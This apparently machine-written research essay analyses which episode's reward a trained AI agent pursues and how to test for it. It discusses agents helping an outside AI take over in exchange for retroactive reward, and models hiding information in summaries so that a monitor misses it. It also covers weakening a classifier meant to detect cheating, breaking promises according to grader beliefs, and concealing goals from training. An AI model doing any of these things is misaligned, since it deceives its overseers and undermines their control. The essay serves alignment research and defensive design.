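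Each helper also has an incentive to leave the risk to the others. Suppose that 20 agents could help an outsider, and each one that does adds 2 percentage points to the outsider's chance of winning. Helping lowers an agent's reward by 0.01 whether or not the outsider wins. If the outsider wins, it adds 0.1 to the reward of each of the 20 agents, including those that didn't help. An agent's own help then raises its expected reward by only 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, which is less than the 0.01 it loses, so it refuses. If all 20 helped, each would expect to gain 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.03.

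The outsider could solve this by paying only those who helped. An agent that expects the 19 others to help then gains 0.03 by joining them and nothing by refusing. But an agent joins only if it expects at least five others to do so, and no agent has a reason to go first. The outsider must also be able to tell who helped. If it pays 60% of the helpers and mistakenly pays 40% of the refusers, even the twentieth agent gains only about 0.009 by helping, less than the 0.01 it costs.

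Mallen accepts that if the winner judged poorly, part of the free-rider problem would remain. But these obstacles don't reassure him much, because a little goodwill or a simple habit of cooperating could overcome them. Nobody has observed a takeover in which AIs had to settle such debts, so estimates of v are based only on argument.

### Putting a deadline on the reward

A developer can remove most of the incentive by specifying when a reward must be recorded to count. Suppose episode 17 ends on 5 December 2026. The table compares three ways to finish the instruction "maximize the reward ..." for an agent that adopts the wording as intended.

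| Wording | Developers' correction a week later | Outsider's payment a year later |
|---|---|---|
| "... of episode 17, whenever recorded" | Counts | Counts |
| "... recorded for episode 17 by the end of 5 December 2026" | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| "... recorded for episode 17 by the end of 5 January 2027" | Counts | Doesn't count |

With either deadline, someone who takes control of the record a year later can change its contents, but can't change what somebody had recorded by the deadline, so the bribe in the earlier example has a v of 0. Once the deadline has passed, shared-number agents in later episodes also lose their motive to change the old score.

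A deadline for recording reward excludes late payments even if the objective doesn't number the episode, as in "Maximize the reward recorded for this episode by the end of 5 December". Replacing "this" with "17" does not by itself address retroactive reward, because "maximize reward in episode 17" leaves open whether a late payment counts.

An agent also has to know roughly what the date is. Suppose an agent that has lost track of time gives the outsider a 50% chance of eventually winning, and a 20% chance that such a win would come before the deadline. Then v is 10%, which is enough for the bribe to work. A clock in the prompt would help if the agent trusted it. So would a relative deadline, such as "within an hour of the last action of attempt 7f3a-02", because the agent can be sure that this is near without knowing the date.

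Early deadlines also exclude the developers' own corrections. An agent whose deadline was 5 December has no incentive to avoid a lower score from an audit in late December that finds it hid its mistakes. Some questions can't be scored quickly. *Contest* suggests asking an oracle which research team to fund, also funding a second team chosen at random, and basing the oracle's reward on a judgement made after a year. The reward has to stay open for that year, and anyone who gains control of the judgement in that time can influence the oracle. The deadline should be the earliest one that leaves time for the important checks.

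Someone who controls the record could also enter a backdated reward. As with the edited scores discussed earlier, this works only on an agent that has learned to value the entry itself instead of what was actually recorded before the deadline. A deadline doesn't protect against simulations either, since a simulated episode can have its own clock and record.

### One contract for many episodes

Agents that expect to trade repeatedly might prefer to agree on a common goal. With own-number goals, they can write one as a weighted sum,

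W = w₁R_1 + w₂R_2 + … + w₂₀R_20,

where the weights say how much each episode's reward counts. The formula means the same to every agent that reads it. If all of them adopt it, they rank plans alike, and the common goal is time-consistent because its weights don't depend on who is choosing.

A contract between agents in different episodes can't use the phrase "my episode". Suppose the agents in episodes 17 and 18 agree to give "my episode" a weight of 2 and "your episode" a weight of 1, and they can either add 5 to R_17 or add 3 to R_18. The agent in episode 17 values these options at 10 and 3, so it prefers the first. The agent in episode 18 values them at 5 and 6, so it prefers the second. To resolve the disagreement, they must specify which episode gets the weight of 2 by replacing "my episode" with a number or some other fixed identifier.

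In the button game, pressing in any episode n before the last changes W by w_n − 10w_(n+1). If the weights are equal, this change is −9 times the common weight, so the agents in episodes 1 to 19 don't press and the agent in episode 20 does. If each weight is more than ten times the next, every agent presses, as they would without a contract.

Suppose the agents follow CDT, know their numbers and can bind themselves before episode 1. Under a contract with equal weights, they would get these rewards:

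| Episode | Reward without the contract | Reward with the contract | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 19 | −9 each | 0 each | +9 each |
| 20 | −9 | 1 | +10 |

The contract raises the total by 171, but the agent in episode 1 loses a point by joining, so it refuses unless the others compensate it. Letting it press would make each later agent want an exemption too, which would start the unravelling described earlier.

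The compensation therefore has to come from outside the game. If the reward system lets episode 2 transfer 1.5 points to episode 1, R_1 is 1.5 instead of 1 and R_2 is −1.5 instead of −9, so both agents gain by signing.

The contract has to specify this payment. With equal weights, moving points from R_2 to R_1 leaves W unchanged, so agents that maximize W are indifferent to paying. Giving R_1 a weight of 2 and the other rewards a weight of 1 would make them prefer to pay, and the first agent would still refrain, since 2 is less than 10. But every further point they moved would also raise W, so the contract would need to cap the payment.

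If the second agent isn't bound to make the transfer, it is in the hitchhiker's position. The first agent has already spared it by the time it runs, so under CDT the second agent keeps its 1.5 points. Even if the second agent is bound, a transfer made during episode 2 comes too late to count if R_1 means the reward recorded by the end of episode 1. The launcher would have to credit the transfer to episode 1 in advance and deduct it from episode 2 when that episode begins. Otherwise the first agent does better by staying out of the contract and pressing the button.

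## Testing which goal a system acts on

An evaluator can't read a finished system's goal directly and has to infer it from the system's behavior. In episode 17, all three goals lead to the same choices, and correlated decisions can make a myopic agent act as if it cared about other episodes. A useful test therefore has to vary both the episode the system is in and the system's relation to the agent it could help.

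### One point or ten

The tester puts the system in a numbered episode and offers it two options. It can keep 1 point for its own episode, or give up that point so that another episode gets 10. The button game offers the same choice, since refraining there gives up 1 point and spares the next episode a loss of 10. Here, though, the tester picks the episode that benefits. The tester varies four things:

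- the wording of the goal ("this episode", the number of the system's own episode, or 17 in every episode)
- the number of the episode the system is in
- the number of the episode it can help
- the agent in that other episode, which may be a copy of the system or a different model, and may or may not face the same choice

A single transcript can't show whether an agent has an own-number goal or a shared-number goal, because in episode 17 the agent reads "maximize reward in episode 17" under either one. The goals differ only in what agents in other episodes read, so the tester has to offer the choice in several episodes.

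In the first three rows of the table, the other agent can do nothing in return. In the last two, episodes 18 and 19 run at the same time, and each agent can give 10 points to the other. An EDT agent then gives if it thinks the other is more than 55% likely to make the same choice. The table assumes that it thinks this of a copy but not of a different model. The last column shows an agent that wants the highest total over all episodes.

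| Choice | Indexical or own-number goal, CDT | Indexical or own-number goal, EDT | Shared-number goal (17) | Total over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 17, can help 18 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Give |
| In 16, can help 17 | Keep | Keep | Give | Give |
| In 18, can help 19 | Keep | Keep | No preference | Give |
| In 18 and 19, copies can help each other | Keep | Give | No preference | Give |
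| In 18 and 19, different models can help each other | Keep | Keep | No preference | Give |

The second row shows whether a system follows the number it reads. If a system in episode 16 reads "maximize reward in episode 17" and still keeps its point, it has either taken "episode 17" to mean the current episode or ignored the instruction. The tester can ask the system which episode the goal refers to, preferably in a separate run so that the question doesn't influence the choice.

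Comparing the third and fourth rows helps to show whether a system gives to a copy because their choices are correlated or because it values the copy's reward. An EDT agent with a myopic goal gives only if the copy also has a choice to make. A system that also gives to a copy with no choice probably values that copy's reward. However, an updateless agent with an indexical goal might give in both cases, because before it read its episode number, it could have turned out to be the copy receiving the points. This game can't distinguish such an agent from one that values every copy's reward equally.

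The tester can learn more by changing the size of the gift. If a system values a point in the other episode at w times a point in its own, it gives b points when w · b is more than 1. A system that starts giving when the gift passes 4 points therefore has a w of about 0.25. A CDT agent with an indexical goal never gives, however large b is. An EDT agent that expects a copy to match its choice 90% of the time gives when 0.9b exceeds 1 + 0.1b, which is when b is above 1.25.

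Another variation hides the current episode's number and always lets the system help the next episode. As in the button game, a shared-number agent that thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the 20 episodes always gives up its point, while an indexical agent and an own-number agent that trusts its label both keep theirs.

Where the table predicts no preference, a system may still have a habit, such as always choosing the first option. In some runs, the tester should swap the order of the options and replace the run numbers with random IDs. Each condition also needs many runs. With 100 runs in each of two conditions and rates of giving near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

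### Why a prompted goal is weaker evidence

Writing the goal into the prompt makes the test easy to run, but it mixes the effect of the stated goal with the system's tendency to follow instructions. A helpful model may keep its point only because the user asked it to maximize this episode's reward. Its choice shows how it interprets the wording, which is useful to people who write prompts, but not what it would pursue if nobody stated a goal.

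The model may also not believe the prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, say that experiments of this kind can sometimes detect reward-seeking but can't measure it reliably, because models can be suspicious of claims in their context. A model that suspects a test might choose the option it thinks the testers want. It might also notice that the points are only text and that no training algorithm will act on them.

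Training gives stronger evidence. A developer could train three copies of one model, each on rewards that fit one of the three goals, then remove the goal from the prompt and offer each copy choices that the training didn't include. The training has to cover episodes where the goals lead to different actions. For the shared-number goal, this means reinforcing actions in episode 16 according to their effect on R_17. Training only in episode 17 would reinforce all three goals equally.

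Even then, a model could learn a narrow rule, such as "give in episode 16 and keep in episode 17", without wanting a high reward in any episode. The developer can make this explanation less likely by changing how the system can help. For instance, the developer could let the system leave a useful file for episode 17 instead of giving that episode points. If the system leaves the file even though doing so lowers the reward in its own episode, a rule about points can't explain why.

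### What myopic training has produced

No published study seems to compare "this episode" with "episode 17" directly, but several experiments vary one part of the test. The earliest is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), where agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1.

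| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learning algorithms to ignore all later rewards, so the agents should have learned to defect. They called this a unit test, after the small checks programmers run on software. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

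Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of these agents failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, even though the method that trained each agent still excluded later rewards. The Q-learning agents also failed in three of five runs, in which they kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

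Krueger and colleagues give two explanations for the failures under population-based training. Selection can respond to rewards over a longer period than the learning method does. It can also pick up a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and so is collecting the benefit. An EDT agent would use the same correlation in its reasoning, but these agents each consisted of a single adjustable number and couldn't reason. So if a system in the proposed test gives only to copies, that alone doesn't show that it follows EDT.

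The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level of the simple agents in most settings, but it still reached as much as 20% with ten agents and a replacement round after every step. The remedy also worked poorly in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the system change its users' interests faster.

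Later work tried myopic training on language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", a method that reinforces each step of a task only for that step's reward. An overseer adds to this reward based on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what the step leads to. Since each step has its own reward, it counts as a separate episode under Mallen's definition.

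In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its training score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, it got a lower training score but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times.

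In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor failed to notice. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

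The last experiment used a simple grid where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both into the hole. A fully myopic agent didn't do this.

Myopic training thus prevented multi-step cheating, but it's less clear what goal it produced. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method only removes the incentive that training gives for such cheating. A model might still cheat over several steps for another reason, such as a character its developers gave it. A model that writes careful tests might do so to get the current step's reward, to get the overseer's approval, or simply out of habit.

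The test-writing experiment can't settle this, because a model could cheat while giving up little or no reward on the first step. That reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered, so simple and thorough tests could earn the same reward. A model that aimed only to maximize first-step reward would have no reason to choose one over the other. A more informative experiment would offer the trained model a choice in which helping the next step lowers the reward for the current one.

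They also found that the source of the approval matters. In a variant of the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The trained model learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through the summary, and the cheating returned. So a reward that refers only to the current step can still encourage an agent to influence later steps, if the reward depends on what happens in them.

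### Measuring whose reward a model seeks

A model can have a goal about the reward of any episode only if its beliefs about reward affect what it does. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, measured this effect without relying on claims in a prompt. They trained two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. These preferences are reversed in the other copy's documents.

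The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using list comprehensions minus the second copy's. If the first uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows the leadership's preference has a negative gap, and one that ignores both preferences has a gap near 0.

The researchers applied this method to successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The average gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps stayed close to 0 when the documents set other authorities, such as users and the leadership, against each other. To check the method, they also tried it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified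 model.

The late o3 version's honesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents had described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task. The early version's behaviour differed much less between the two sets of documents.

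These results show that a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, but not which episode's reward it pursues. A model that pursues reward for this episode and one that pursues reward for every instance would both write their current program in the style they believe the grader prefers. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim.

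With different documents, the method could test whether the model cares about later episodes. One copy's documents could say that list comprehensions slightly raise the current episode's score but greatly lower the scores of later ones, and the other copy's could say the same about loops. The gap would then be positive for a model that cares only about the current episode and negative for one that cares about all episodes.

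An experiment Anthropic published in 2025 is weak evidence of a wider goal. Researchers trained a model in a way that led it to cheat for reward, then asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that detects such cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without making this obvious, although nobody was going to apply the classifier to the model's own episode.

Woodruff and Mallen consider this weak evidence because the researchers built the model to study cheating. The case also has the same problem as the MONA experiment, since an agent with no interest in other episodes could have written either a weak prompt or a good one if both earned the same reward. The evidence would be stronger if the model weakened the classifier even when the researchers rewarded it for an effective one.

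### Copies and predictors

The last part of the test is how a system treats its copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, a player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool that benefits both players. GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. Long and Teplica told each model either that its opponent was another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing against itself. They also told each model to pursue the common good or its own payoff, or gave it no such aim.

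The researchers ran 100 games for each combination of prompts. They then repeated the study with reworded prompts, without reminding the models of their opponent in each round and without asking for their reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when it believed it was facing itself.

| Model | Both told to pursue the common good | Both told to pursue their own payoff | Common good, second study | Own payoff, second study |
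|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the models with a selfish goal contributed more when playing a supposed copy of themselves, as EDT predicts. But the models told to pursue the common good contributed less, which correlated decisions don't explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. After the changes in the second study, the effect for selfish models nearly vanished, and it changed sign for two of the four.

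In a third study, four real instances of the same model played together in 50 games per condition. With a selfish goal, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that the others were copies, Llama 4 contributed less, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference. Testers therefore can't assume that the word "copy" has the same effect on every model.

Two features of the design also make the results hard to interpret. A game of 20 rounds gives even a CDT agent a reason to cooperate, because the other player can respond in later rounds. A single-round game would avoid this. In the selfish prompts, the goal was to maximize "your" points, and a model that believes it is playing both sides might count both players' points as its own. Writing "the points of player A" would rule out that reading, just as replacing "this episode" with "episode 17" fixes which episode is meant.

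How a model understands "you" could affect the other conditions too, given the identity experiments in *The Artificial Self* described earlier. A tester who describes the other agent as a copy should therefore describe the system itself the same way in every condition, or vary that description separately.

Language models can now reason well about the relevant decision problems. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about agents that face near copies of themselves or accurate predictions of their behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the 407 questions about what follows from a given theory or situation. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, which also reports the benchmark's results. If a recent model doesn't cooperate with a copy in the test,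 it probably isn't because it has missed the argument for cooperating.

Another 130 DTBench questions ask what a model would recommend and have no agreed answers. After the training in prisoner's dilemmas described earlier, 24 of Kimi K2.6's answers to these questions changed from EDT's recommendation to CDT's, and two changed the other way. A result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

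An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, gave seven leading models Newcomb's problem. This problem is like the earlier one with two transparent boxes, except that the box that may hold $1,000,000 is closed. In their answers, all seven models took only the closed box and left the $1,000, as EDT and FDT recommend.

The author then replaced the $1 million with $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, which the author took as a sign that they weren't reasoning from principle. But EDT and FDT can require this switch. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of about $991 and taking both about $1,010. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same expected values as DeepSeek but still took one box.

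In another case, a gene causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A simple version of EDT advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the gene, whereas CDT and FDT advise smoking. All the models that answered said they would smoke, which, combined with their first answers, fits FDT best. But each model was asked only a few times, and the models may have repeated published discussions of these famous problems. An unfamiliar choice about episode rewards would be a better test of how they decide.

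### Estimates of which goal training yields

Without a direct measurement, people have to rely on judgement. Woodruff and Mallen tentatively estimate a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model in use in the near future would seek reward only for its current episode. They give the other 45% to models that want reward more widely, for example for every instance with the same weights. Of that, 25 percentage points go to models that hide this goal during training so that training won't change it, and 20 to models that don't hide it.

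They favour the narrower goal partly because they doubt that models will soon be good at protecting their goals from training, and partly because they expect more training in which episodes affect one another. For example, developers might reward a model in one episode for honestly reporting how it cheated in another. A model that hid the cheating would lose reward, so training would discourage the wider goal. Current training mostly lacks such interactions, so a wider goal is more likely to survive.

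A developer could test part of this argument by training one copy of a model in isolated episodes and another in episodes where helping others lowers its own reward. If Woodruff and Mallen are right, the second copy should keep its point more often when both face the choice between one point and ten. But it might do so either because it no longer cares about other episodes or because it has learned to hide that it does. To tell these apart, the developer would need a choice that the model doesn't recognise as a test.
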